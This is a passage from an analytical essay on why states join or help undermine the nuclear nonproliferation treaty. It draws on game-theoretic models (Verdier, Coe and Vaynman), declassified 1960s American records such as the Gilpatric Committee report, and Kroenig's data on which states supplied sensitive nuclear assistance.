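If *d* is 2 and inspectors miss one cheat in four, the reward and the penalty for cheating are both 4. Suppose the rival has joined and is complying. A state that also complies gets 4. A state that refuses gets 6 from arming alone and loses 2 to the penalty for refusing, leaving 4. A state that cheats gets 6 from arming, plus a one-in-four chance of keeping the reward, minus a three-in-four chance of the penalty, for a total of 6 + 1 − 3 = 4. The cartel's offer is therefore just enough to make complying as good as refusing or cheating.

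The formulas show how bribes and threats can replace each other. A harsher penalty for staying out of the treaty lets the cartel offer a smaller reward. But the harsher penalty also brings in states that find it harder to do without the bomb, so the penalty for cheating has to rise as well.

The cartel must then deal with many pairs of rivals at once. A single treaty with the same terms for everyone saves a great deal of negotiation, but its reward must be large enough to attract the most reluctant state it targets, so every other member gets more than it needed to join. Separate deals avoid this excess, but the cartel has to negotiate each one. Verdier shows that the cartel does best to offer only the treaty to states with mild rivalries and to add individual deals for states with stronger ones. It leaves out the states with the fiercest rivalries, because they would demand too much to join,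 and punishes them for staying out.

Real states divide roughly this way. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly, partly for access to American fuel for research reactors. South Korea took more persuasion. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

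Verdier also ran a statistical test on the dates when countries ratified the treaty, using their histories of conflict as one measure of rivalry. He reports that a country's cost of compliance and the individual rewards and threats it received were related to its decision to join. The test supports his account of how states sorted themselves but does not measure how much any of them gained.

### Who gains in Verdier's model

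States that needed little persuading do well, because the treaty gives them the same reward as the most reluctant state in their group. If the reward is 4, a state whose rivalry is only 6 would have joined without any reward, since 6 − 4 − 2 is 0, so all 4 is surplus. Verdier's extreme case is Saint Lucia, which would have complied even if the cartel had charged it for joining.

A state with an individual deal gets only enough to make it join, but it also benefits because its rival joins too and the arms race ends. The table gives the payoffs for a state with a rivalry of 10, using the same numbers as before.

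| Outcome | Payoff | Compared with an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, both rivals arm | −4 | 0 |
| Both rivals join | +4 | +8 |
| The state joins, its rival stays out and arms | −6 | −2 |
| Both stay out, arm and pay the penalty | −6 | −2 |

When both rivals join on individual terms, each gains *z* − *d* compared with an arms race. This gain is larger for fiercer rivalries, unless the price is so high that the cartel gives up on the pair. Ford's defence of the treaty relies on a similar claim.

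The third row of the table shows a state that joins while its rival stays out. In the example, that state ends up worse off than in an arms race, and it joins only because the penalty for refusing would leave it just as badly off. Verdier assumes that the two rivals in a pair are equally intense, so they join or stay out together. But in the Middle East, Egypt joined and Israel did not, although Egypt received American reassurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region.

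### When the superpowers disagree

Both models depend on agreement among the nuclear powers. Verdier assumes this agreement by treating them as one player. Coe and Vaynman explain it, but for a world with two superpowers. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asked what would happen if the United States were no longer willing or able to enforce nonproliferation, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union had.

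Petrovics (2026), in the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, shows that this cooperation outlasted the Cold War. Russia was a leading partner in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and in UN sanctions on North Korea, and China's help against the North Korean programme was critical. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal, and China began to call for relief from the sanctions on North Korea. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it came to rely on Iranian and North Korean arms. It now opposes American pressure on both countries and shares more technology with them. China buys more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020.

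This looks much like the exploitation that collusion was supposed to prevent. Iran supplies weapons to Russia and oil to China, while the United States bears most of the burden of enforcement. It bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026. Pressure from one superpower is also less effective because, as Petrovics points out, the target can turn to another for support.

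She argues that cooperation would still serve all three. If the treaty fails, some of the new nuclear states could be American allies close to Russia or China. Japan and South Korea already discuss nuclear capabilities of their own, and Poland and Germany have called for American weapons to be stationed further forward. The treaty also protects all three countries' status as recognised nuclear powers. Petrovics urged Washington to accept a Russian offer to extend New START for a year, but that agreement expired the following month.

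Her argument shows that Russia and China would lose if American allies armed. It is less convincing as a reason for them to help against Iran, because Washington has its own reasons to keep Seoul and Tokyo from building the bomb, and Moscow and Beijing can benefit from that restraint whether or not they help. The Soviet Union had more to gain from a bargain in the 1960s, since the United States had been sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. A similar bargain would be easier to imagine now if Washington seemed ready to let its Asian allies arm. Kroenig's point that Russia and China might welcome an Iranian bomb is another reason to doubt that they would help.

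In *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of past nuclear cooperation between great powers, McDonnell called the near-term prospects for cooperation "very dim" but saw no reason to assume they would stay that way. Petrovics adds that many earlier agreements came at times of tension.

No country has joined the nuclear-armed states since North Korea first tested in 2006, so the treaty has survived several years of open disagreement among the powers that enforce it. Perhaps the willing majority is larger, or less dependent on enforcement, than Coe and Vaynman suppose. It may also be too early to tell, since a weapons programme takes years. Kaplow (2014) argues that states look to a treaty's track record when they decide whether to comply. If so, the treaty will be tested when a spoiler succeeds and its neighbours have to respond.

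### How the gains divide

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the willing majority gets the world it prefers and the superpowers do the work of policing it. The superpowers also gain, or they would not enforce the treaty, while the spoilers lose. The superpowers gain less when they have to coerce more states, because each one adds to the work of enforcement. Critics who call the treaty a cartel tend to assume the reverse. Since coerced states lose too, both the superpowers and the other members do better under a treaty that most members want.

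Neither model settles which group gains more. In Verdier's model, *V* is the value the cartel places on one state giving up the bomb. Suppose that threatening a penalty costs the cartel half the penalty's size. Each state in the example then costs the cartel 7, with 4 for the reward and 3 for the two threats. If *V* is 12, the cartel gains 5 from each state and the state gains 8. If *V* is 20, the cartel gains 13 and the state still gains 8. Kroenig's five costs are in effect the components of *V*, and his argument requires *V* to be large, but Verdier's model allows either value.

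Verdier also assumes that the cartel keeps its promises. Much of what it offers consists of security guarantees, which benefit a state only if the guarantor honours them later. He himself links the acceleration of North Korea's programme to Moscow's withdrawal of its guarantees around 1991. In Ukraine's case, American mediation and money accompanied the Russian pledge. The nuclear powers got their side of that bargain when the warheads left in the 1990s, but Ukraine's side depended on Russia's conduct for as long as the two countries shared a border.

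## Declassified records: what American and Soviet officials wanted to protect

Coe and Vaynman's model and Verdier's both assume what the great powers wanted. Declassified papers can be used to check that assumption because they show what officials told one another in private. But the papers can mislead, because officials often wrote to win arguments inside the government. The historian Francis Gavin also warns in *Rethinking the Bomb* that presidents sometimes took contradictory positions in secret meetings or were just letting off steam.

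### Gavin's thesis

Gavin (2015) argued in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a pillar of American grand strategy after 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up the world economy. He uses "inhibition" for any effort to slow, halt or reverse the spread, or to limit the consequences once a country had the bomb. In his view, treaties, alliances, arms sales, sanctions and threats of war all served this purpose, though historians usually explain them in other ways.

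Much of his evidence concerns friendly countries. Washington threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with pariah status if they built the bomb and offered them protection if they did not. It pressed even Britain, its closest ally, to give up its weapons or put them under American control. It also worked with the Soviet Union against the nuclear ambitions of its own allies, which is hard to explain if containing Moscow was its only aim.

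Gavin gives two motives, protection from nuclear attack and freedom of action, which the article's abstract does not rank. In *To Stem the Tide*, written for a wider audience in the same month, Gavin (2015) called freedom of action the "primary driver". He reasoned that any state or terrorist group that used a nuclear weapon against the United States would be committing suicide, so Washington has less reason to fear an attack than to resent being deterred. He wrote that the bomb allows "a sixth-rate state like North Korea" to affect American policy. His argument is very close to Kroenig's.

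The reasoning about suicide is Gavin's own, however. It explains why an official might have worried little about an attack, but only documents could show that officials thought this way. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* makes this harder to believe, because it argues that American leaders never accepted the vulnerability that deterrence theorists recommended. They agreed only reluctantly to numerical equality with the Soviet Union, then spent heavily on accurate missiles, missile defence and ways of tracking Soviet submarines. They may have trusted deterrence more against a country with ten warheads than against one with thousands, but that would also need evidence.

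The most relevant documents date from 1964 and 1965, when the American government was arguing about China's first nuclear test. Gavin wrote about that argument in an earlier article, which the Belfer Center summarises.

### Whether to attack China's programme

Kennedy and Johnson both considered using force against China's nuclear programme, which would have been about the most drastic way to protect American freedom of action. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed little interest. Gavin writes that Washington asked Moscow to join it in military strikes. If he means this approach, he puts it strongly, since Harriman was told to sound Khrushchev out.

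The following spring, the State Department's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964) set out several ways of attacking the Chinese facilities, covert action among them. Its listed recipients included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the director of the CIA. In another paper that month, Robert Johnson, one of the department's leading China experts, dealt with the wider consequences of a Chinese bomb. According to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, a collection of declassified documents, Johnson played down the immediate military threat. He thought Chinese leaders wanted a deterrent and were unlikely to take great risks, and he ruled out a pre-emptive strike except in response to major Chinese aggression.

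If Robert Johnson was right about Chinese intentions, the bomb's main military effect would be to make an American attack on China more dangerous, which is the first of Kroenig's five costs. Yet Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify great political costs or high military risks. He was willing to accept that danger, perhaps because few Americans wanted to attack China. The United States had fought Chinese troops in Korea and had no plan to invade the mainland.

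Others were more alarmed. A Pentagon paper of 7 October 1964, possibly by Henry Rowen, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, was probably typical of officials who expected a nuclear China to become so dangerous that the United States would have to attack its weapons plants. *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, a secret draft planning statement, had the more modest aim of minimising the harm to American interests and, where possible, turning the event to American advantage. It has whole sections on reassurance, presumably of worried Asian governments, and an annex on the offshore islands that Taiwan held close to the Chinese coast. The annex suggests a concern with American freedom of action, since the United States might actually have had to fight a war over those islands.

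A strike also needed good intelligence. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test a weapon until some time after the end of 1964. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed because he doubted that the Chinese would put up a 325-foot tower at their test site unless a test was near. China tested on 16 October. But neither Whiting nor his colleagues knew that the plant making China's weapons-grade material was already running, so a strike based on this intelligence might well have left it standing.

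By then the president's senior advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike, as McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recorded after a meeting on 15 September. The idea came up again after the test. In December, George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the options, including dropping a sabotage team by air from Taiwan, which officials had apparently considered seriously earlier that year. He rejected Robert Johnson's conclusion and saw greater benefits in an attack than Johnson had. The main benefit Burr mentions is that a successful attack could discourage other countries from imitating China.

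Rathjens's case for force therefore rested largely on what other governments would do next. A planner who cared mainly about the freedom to fight China would have written about Taiwan, Korea or the offshore islands. His argument is compatible with a concern for American freedom of action, since each country that followed China in building nuclear weapons might have limited the United States somewhere else, but it does not depend on that concern.

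### The Gilpatric Committee

China's test also exposed a disagreement over whether more nuclear states would be bad for the United States. At a meeting in November 1964, Rusk said he was not convinced that Washington should oppose every new nuclear state. He could imagine situations in which it might be desirable for Japan or India to have nuclear weapons, and he asked why the United States should always have to be the one to use them against China. McNamara replied that neither country was ever likely to have a suitable deterrent.

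Johnson had just appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, known as the Gilpatric Committee after its chairman, Roswell Gilpatric, a Wall Street lawyer and former deputy defence secretary. Its ten members included former CIA director Allen Dulles and former NATO commander Alfred Gruenther. Judging by its report and Burr's notes, it had four broad options. The United States could accept or even welcome friendly countries getting the bomb, as Rusk had suggested, or continue its existing efforts. It could also try much harder to stop proliferation through treaties and pressure, or it could attack China's weapons plants.

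The committee unanimously favored a greater effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It admitted that Indian or Japanese weapons might be a tempting counterweight to China's, but did not believe the spread would stop there. Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would then be unrealistic to hope that Germany and other European countries would hold back. The committee thought existing efforts were too weak because the world was close to a point of no return. It considered recommending an attack on China but left the idea out of its report.

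Its reasons are the best single piece of evidence for Gavin's argument. It warned that new arsenals, "however primitive" and even in friendly hands, would complicate the balance with the Soviet Union. As more countries built them, "our diplomatic and military influence would wane", and Americans would feel strong pressure to "retreat to isolation" to avoid being drawn into a nuclear war. Two of Kroenig's five costs, entanglement and lost influence, appear here more than forty years before he listed them.

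The same pages give other reasons. The committee warned that nuclear programmes would waste developing countries' money, sharpen hostility between neighbours and make arms control harder. It also warned that new nuclear powers, some perhaps in the western hemisphere, would eventually each be able to kill millions of Americans. Defences might reduce the danger, but "millions of American lives would always be at risk". The committee did not rank these harms, and someone arguing that fear of attack came first could quote it as easily as Gavin can.

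The concessions the members proposed are at least as informative as their reasons. They proposed that the United States offer India assurances against nuclear attack, which would have committed it to another possible war with China. They would have relaxed American positions on moving nuclear weapons through proposed nuclear-free zones. They also wanted a complete test ban and an agreement with Moscow to freeze missiles and bombers, then cut them by perhaps 30 per cent. All of this would have limited American freedom of action. A government might still have accepted these limits to avoid worse ones later, but a fear of nuclear war explains the proposals at least as well.

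Walt Rostow's *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964) raises a different problem for the power-projection argument. Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote the paper for the committee. He listed the considerations that had moved governments towards the bomb, such as national pride, a seat at the highest level of East–West diplomacy and a reserve deterrent in case alliances failed. He also listed those that held them back. A small nuclear power facing a superpower alone would struggle to deter it credibly, and the superpower would promptly target the small power's weapons and factories.

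Rostow presented these as arguments that influenced other governments, not quite as his own beliefs. But he wanted American diplomats to strengthen them, and he suggested tactfully making Tokyo more aware of how vulnerable a small force would be. If he also believed them, he had little reason to fear that a small arsenal would close off American options. His paper mainly discusses how to persuade India and Japan to stay non-nuclear by giving them other sources of prestige and more confidence in American power. He also wanted Washington to take a tougher line with allies, telling them that those who built independent forces "thereby circumscribe the U.S. commitment to their defense". That warning makes sense only if allies valued American protection more than a bomb of their own.

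The committee gave its report to Johnson on 21 January 1965. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes Bundy warning Johnson that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that there would be no public discussion for the time being. According to Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Rusk called the report "as explosive as a nuclear weapon". Johnson restricted it to his most senior officials and never formally issued the directive the committee had drafted. The report therefore shows what ten well-connected men believed, but most of them no longer held office, and the secretary of state disagreed with much of it.

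Its influence is uncertain. Seaborg thought other events mattered more, but Spurgeon Keeny, who directed the committee's staff, believed it taught Johnson to take the problem seriously and prepared him to back a treaty in 1966.

In public, the government spoke only of the common good. The White House release that accompanied Johnson's *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee* described the subject as problems for "world peace and security" that arose as more countries became able to build the bomb. In its secret report, the committee added the waning of American influence, as a sceptic would expect. But it also told the president, in secret, that the dangers affected all countries and gave them a common interest in stopping the spread. Its members had no foreign audience to impress, so they probably believed it.

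### Germany and the superpower talks

West Germany was the main obstacle to a treaty. Johnson and Rusk were committed to the multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and shared among West Germany and other allies. They hoped it would satisfy the Germans and keep them from building their own nuclear weapons. Moscow considered any such arrangement incompatible with a nonproliferation treaty.

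The Gilpatric Committee split over the question. Some members thought something like the multilateral force might be essential. Others thought consulting the Germans more closely on nuclear plans would be enough, particularly if Washington made clear that American troops would not stay in a nuclear-armed Germany. A third group wanted to give more weight to German reunification, which they thought the Germans could not achieve if they had the bomb. All three groups agreed that work on a treaty should not wait for an answer. According to the summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1965), when Rusk discussed the report with the West German ambassador in July 1965, it was still undecided whether a treaty should allow arrangements of this kind.

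The talks moved quickly after the multilateral force lost momentum. A history by ACDA, the American arms control agency, dates the breakthrough to between September 1966 and August 1967. Leopoldo Nuti, in the forum that Maddux introduced, says the decisive point was the wording of Article I, which bans transferring nuclear weapons.

Nuti's most explicit Soviet evidence comes from Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty "is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. He said that if India, Pakistan or another neutral country got the bomb, it would cause no serious international tension, whereas West German weapons would risk a third world war. In 1967 and 1968, Indian criticism of the treaty annoyed Moscow largely because it might encourage Bonn to resist too. West Germany had signed by 1974, which gave Moscow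 another reason to stay silent about India's test that year.

This is one diplomat's remark, but Soviet conduct bears it out. It suggests a government worried about a particular country and a particular war. Kroenig could answer that Soviet armies in East Germany could have invaded West Germany far more easily than they could have occupied India, so a German bomb would have taken a real military option away from Moscow. But Poland and Czechoslovakia, which could not have invaded West Germany alone, had suffered German occupation within living memory and had at least as much to fear from a German bomb. The power to invade and the danger of being attacked both gave Moscow reason to oppose a German bomb, so its opposition cannot show which motive was stronger.

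### Why policy changed in the 1960s

Nuti accepts that the United States generally tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but he argues that Gavin puts slightly too much emphasis on continuity, when the exceptions are more interesting and harder to explain. In the 1950s, after a crisis in NATO, the Eisenhower administration chose to share nuclear weapons with its allies in a limited way. By 1960, a congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe found that American control over some weapons had become dangerously weak. Even if sharing was a way of discouraging independent European nuclear forces, a government that put nonproliferation first would probably not have let that happen.

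Nuti attributes the change of course to strategic parity, when Soviet nuclear forces became roughly equal to American ones. While the United States was almost out of Soviet reach, it could station missiles in Europe and give allies some say over them with little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could hit American cities, an ally's mistake might lead to the destruction of New York. The Berlin and Cuban crises made this danger clear, and both superpowers wanted to settle the situation in Europe and keep control of their weapons in few hands. Nuti therefore regards the nonproliferation treaty as partly a result of the superpowers' need to live with each other. He thinks Gavin, and especially Coe and Vaynman, treat the treaty too much as a cause.

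Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, explains the same change differently. He argues that American policy before 1964 was quite tolerant. Eisenhower thought that European allies should have nuclear weapons, partly so that American troops could come home. Kennedy worried more, but would not give up the multilateral force. Miller reasons that an ally's bomb helps Washington by strengthening deterrence against a shared enemy and freeing American forces for other uses, while stopping the ally may use up a good deal of goodwill. In his view, opposing every new nuclear state makes sense only if one state's bomb leads others to build their own.

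China's test made officials believe that the bomb would spread from one country to another. The Soviet Union, Britain and France were established industrial powers whose main adversaries already had the bomb when they tested. China was poor, and its test brought the bomb to a region that had none. Other poor countries could now conclude that they might be able to build one too, and China's neighbours had a new reason to try. The Gilpatric Committee's forecast of a chain from India or Japan to Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and Germany is the kind of evidence Miller needs.

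American leaders wanted freedom of action in 1955 as much as in 1965, and if anything they had more of it to protect, so this motive cannot explain the sudden change in policy. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell, 2023) holds that American power strengthened both the motive and the means to prevent proliferation. That seems right in general, but the 1950s, when American superiority was greatest, were also the years of nuclear sharing. Something else must have turned a standing preference into a policy that required sacrifices. Both candidates, Soviet parity and fear of a chain reaction of proliferation, have more to do with danger than with lost freedom of action.

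The standing preference may still explain a lot. Miller says that the fear that one country's bomb will lead to others is not the basic reason for American opposition to proliferation. That fear does not explain why the next bomb would be bad. He assumes that Washington wanted to protect its dominant position, and he writes that an enemy's bomb irreversibly limits the use of force against that enemy. His account therefore agrees with Kroenig's about enemies but not about friends.

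American officials tended to exaggerate how consistent US nonproliferation policy had been. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, notes that background papers from the Johnson years described every administration since 1945 as trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which many historians think made proliferation easier.

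### Israel and Pakistan

The Gilpatric Committee wanted Washington to keep assuring Israel against being overrun by Egypt, but to withdraw the assurance if Israel built a bomb. Rostow had explained why this might fail. The Israelis feared an Arab attack so fast that Western help would come too late, so a promise of help was worth little to them. He thought the risk of damaging relations with the United States was the only major restraint on them.

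Washington never carried out such a threat. By 1969 Israel had the capability, and President Nixon reached an understanding with its prime minister, Golda Meir, that Israel would neither test a weapon nor declare one. The Reagan administration later made similar arrangements with Pakistan and South Africa. The scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that these deals still served nonproliferation, because a hidden bomb puts less pressure on neighbours to respond. That is plausible and fits Miller's theory that an open test sets off most of the chain reaction. But Julia Macdonald, reviewing their article in the same forum, suspects that Washington would have pushed harder if the three countries had mattered less to it. For example, it could have made the sale of F-4 fighters to Israel conditional on signing the treaty.

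Nuti treats these cases as exceptions explained by more urgent priorities. Reagan cared more about resisting Soviet expansion than about the treaty. The Soviet Union was willing to tolerate a possible Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities once its relations with Pakistan had soured after the invasion of Afghanistan.

The cases of Israel and Pakistan count much more against the idea that Washington pursued inhibition as an independent goal, against friends and enemies alike, than against the idea that it wanted freedom of action. Israel's bomb was for use against Cairo in an emergency, and Rostow did not think the Israelis contemplated a confrontation with a superpower. The United States had no wish to invade Israel or Pakistan. Enforcing nonproliferation against Pakistan would have meant losing the country through which Washington sent arms to the Afghan resistance. Washington gave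 up a little future freedom of action in South Asia to keep a great deal of present freedom against the Soviet Union. This is what one would expect if a state's loss from another country's bomb depends on how likely the state is to want to intervene there, as well as on whether it can.

The trade can also be read as anti-Soviet policy, in which freedom of action was only a means of opposing the Soviet Union. Harold Brown's willingness to set aside the objection to Pakistan's programme shows that something else mattered more, but it doesn't show why he had objected.

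### If fear of nuclear war had come first

Many documents show that American officials valued freedom of action, but it is harder to show that this was their chief motive for opposing proliferation, partly because it is hard to separate from fear of nuclear war. A small arsenal restrains a great power by making it fear a nuclear war, so an official who wrote about the risk of war may have been thinking of American deaths, of interventions that would no longer be possible, or of both. It helps to ask what the records would contain if fear of nuclear war had been the chief motive.

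If fear of war had been the main motive, officials would have ranked cases by the chance that the weapons would go off. Israel and Egypt, and India and Pakistan, would have been near the top, since all four had recently fought wars and could expect more. The committee did name all four. But Washington gave way on Israel and Pakistan, and it was hardest on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection and were therefore easier to press. This counts against fear of war as the main motive, though Washington may only have pressed hardest where its threats were most likely to work.

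The committee also listed American withdrawal as a harm, not a remedy, even though ending commitments near new nuclear states was the surest way for the United States to stay out of other people's nuclear wars. Its members wanted to keep American forces and promises abroad, and to keep the risks low enough to make that possible. This passage fits Gavin's ranking better than anything else in the report.

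Other recommendations fit the opposite ranking. The committee suggested that Washington consider helping France, Britain and even the Soviet Union to develop locks against unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons. A government afraid of nuclear war would want every existing arsenal to be as safe as possible, including its enemy's, but safer Soviet weapons did nothing for American freedom of action, except perhaps by making crises a little less dangerous. The committee also wanted NATO to rely less on battlefield nuclear weapons, and urged a review of policy towards China in the hope of bringing it into arms control.

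Rusk's question about Japan and India comes closest to a case in which the two motives supported different policies. If those countries had built their own weapons, the United States might have had less need to risk a nuclear war with China, but it would have lost influence over both. The wish to avoid nuclear war was thus some reason to take the idea seriously, while the wish to keep influence was a good reason to reject it. The committee did reject it, but the reason it gave was that the spread of nuclear weapons would not stop with two countries. McNamara's reason was that neither country was likely to have a suitable deterrent.

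## Statistics: who helps and who opposes new nuclear states

Officials' papers reveal the motives of a few governments, and only where the archives are open, but what governments do is easier to observe. If the power-projection argument is right, states that could invade a new nuclear state should refuse to help build its arsenal, and states that could not should be more willing to help. Kroenig tested this prediction in a 2009 study of states that supply sensitive nuclear assistance, and in 2014 he ran a second test on the great powers that try to stop new programmes.

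### What counts as help

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), a companion article, defines sensitive assistance narrowly. The definition covers weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Enrichment concentrates the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The definition excludes research reactors, power reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges. It also excludes bombers and missiles, so the American F-4 fighters sold to Israel do not count, although a bomb is of little use without a way to deliver it.

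*Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a note from IGERT, the graduate training programme that supported Kroenig's early research, describes the data for his supplier study, which run from 1951 to 2000. The possible suppliers are the nuclear states and those that had mastered parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, and the possible recipients are all non-nuclear states. Kroenig started from an online database kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, added histories of national programmes, and included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

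The transfers themselves make a short list. The table arranges Kroenig's cases by supplier, with the approximate year in which help began.

| Supplier | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984 or later), Algeria (1986) |
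| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |

There are six suppliers, twelve recipients and fourteen pairs. France, China and Pakistan account for eleven of the pairs.

### What distinguishes the suppliers

*Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a post on the political science site Good Authority, quotes passages from Kroenig's study reporting that his three predictions, about relative power, common enemies and dependence on a superpower, all held. Kroenig concluded that these strategic characteristics of the suppliers mattered most in determining which states gave help.

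NPT members were also less likely to supply nuclear assistance. That finding is hard to separate from the others, because France, China and Pakistan were all outside the treaty when they began each of their transfers, and a government willing to spread the bomb had good reason not to join.

Kroenig found that economic conditions and dependence on trade had little influence on which states gave nuclear help to which others, although journalists had suggested that France helped Israel because of their commercial ties. According to IGERT, he thinks states sometimes supply such help for gain, but not when doing so undermines their own security.

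Several transfers seem not to fit the theory. West Germany depended on American protection as heavily as any country, yet it helped Brazil with both reprocessing and enrichment. Italy, another NATO member without a bomb of its own, helped Iraq. France helped Taiwan in 1975, though it is hard to name an enemy they shared in the way that France and Israel had once shared Egypt. Five years later, France was helping Egypt.

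Kroenig can reply that his theory concerns likelihoods, and that the transfers that never happened matter as much as the fourteen that did. The United States had more to offer than any other supplier and could have helped dozens of countries in each of fifty years, yet it does not appear in the table, and the Soviet Union appears once. Any theory of nuclear assistance has to explain that restraint, and Kroenig's explains it easily. But with so few transfers, each exception weakens the pattern a good deal.

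### France and Israel

The case Kroenig's theory explains best is France's aid to Israel. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq. Over the next several years France built Israel a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. According to Kroenig's sources, Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967.

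Egypt, Israel's main enemy, was supporting a rebellion against France in Algeria. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk Kroenig gave about his 2010 book, the French saw an Israeli bomb as a way to constrain Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Washington refused similar Israeli requests and tried to stop the French. A 1963 National Intelligence Estimate warned that a regional clash could accidentally escalate into one between the superpowers, a risk that did not worry France. By the time American intelligence understood how far the Israeli programme had gone, Washington had few ways left to stop it.

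The historian Alex Wellerstein distrusts quantitative models of political choices but thinks this part of Kroenig's book works very well. He notes that the French archives are open, so historians can see who made the decisions and why, and that the record appears to support Kroenig's logic (Wellerstein 2012).

Two details fit less well. First, French troops landed in Egypt during the 1956 Suez crisis, so France could evidently put an army ashore next to Israel. It was weaker in the region than the United States, but not obviously weak in Kroenig's sense. France had no wish to fight Israel, so the case fits the amended version of his rule better than the original. Second, Algeria became independent in 1962, but French help continued until 1965. The Algerian war explains why the help began better than why it continued, though Nasser remained a rival.

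According to Kroenig, the Americans objected mainly because they feared being drawn into a regional war. This is one of his five costs, but it is the closest to an ordinary fear of nuclear war, and Egyptians and Jordanians had more reason to feel it than Americans did.

### The Soviet Union, China and Britain

The Soviet Union's entry in the table fits Kroenig's argument poorly. It had a land border with China and the largest army in the region, so by his reasoning it should have been among the states least likely to help China build a bomb. But from 1958 to 1960 it "loaned" China key components for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians.

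Kroenig attributes Soviet nuclear help to China to the two countries' shared enemy, the United States. After the 1958 crisis in the Taiwan Strait, Moscow feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be better able to deter one. Moscow helped grudgingly, and only after Beijing had accused it of failing to support China in the crisis. It stopped helping when the two governments fell out.

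That is a sensible account of the decision, but two of the theory's conditions conflict here. Relative power predicted refusal, while the common enemy predicted help. A statistical model can estimate how much weight each condition usually carries, but an analyst could have cited Kroenig to predict either that Moscow would help or that it would refuse. Later events support him more clearly. Waltz's example of a small force that could deter a superpower was China's force against the Soviet Union. Moscow had helped to create the kind of constraint that Kroenig says strong states should avoid.

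Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance does not cover British participation in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the project ended before his data begin. Yet Wellerstein writes that the United States essentially accepted that this participation would lead to a British bomb. The definition also excludes American help to a country that already had weapons, such as the covert technical guidance that Washington gave the French weapons programme from 1974.

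These exclusions are reasonable for a study of why non-nuclear states receive help, but they remove the best-known cases in which a superpower helped friends. Including the British case would add a second superpower to the table, and it would be helping a close ally over which it could certainly project power. That would slightly strengthen the evidence for friendship as the explanation.

### The Khan network

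Three of the fourteen pairs come from the network run by A. Q. Khan, a scientist in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Between 1987 and 2002 the network supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a bomb design to Libya. Many people suspect that Iran and North Korea received a design too, but Kroenig found no firm evidence.

Kroenig argues that Khan acted with the acquiescence and support of the Pakistani government, not as the rogue of popular accounts, at a time when Pakistan and the United States were estranged. He said at the Wilson Center that senior officials "hoped to impose strategic costs on the United States" by arming a group of pariah states.

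Wellerstein accepts that people at very high levels of the Pakistani state permitted the trade to some degree, and perhaps encouraged it, but he doubts that it had a single strategic logic. Pakistan was a fractured state, and it is unclear whose logic an analyst should look for. This also affects the null result for economic motives. A comparison of national incomes could easily miss a motive that was decisive for Khan and his associates, because a sum that is trivial to a national treasury can be large for an individual. Wellerstein thinks nobody may ever know for sure. Kroenig says his model is "probabilistic", which Wellerstein considers a loose way of escaping such uncertainties, and he finds it hard to say what the word means for actual events.

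The dates strengthen his doubts. Khan's dealings with Iran began in 1987, while the Afghan war still made Pakistan a valued American partner. Pakistan had seldom had more to lose by angering the United States, so Kroenig's theory would predict restraint. The two countries became estranged later, which fits the Libyan and North Korean deals better. Iran is also Pakistan's neighbour, and a Pakistani general might have hesitated to help it get the bomb just to inconvenience the United States.

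Kroenig's reading is still possible, since an army can tolerate a corrupt trade whose results it finds useful. But the case gives his theory little independent support. He infers the strategic motive largely from the harm the transfers did to the United States, and they would have done just as much harm if Khan had cared only about money.

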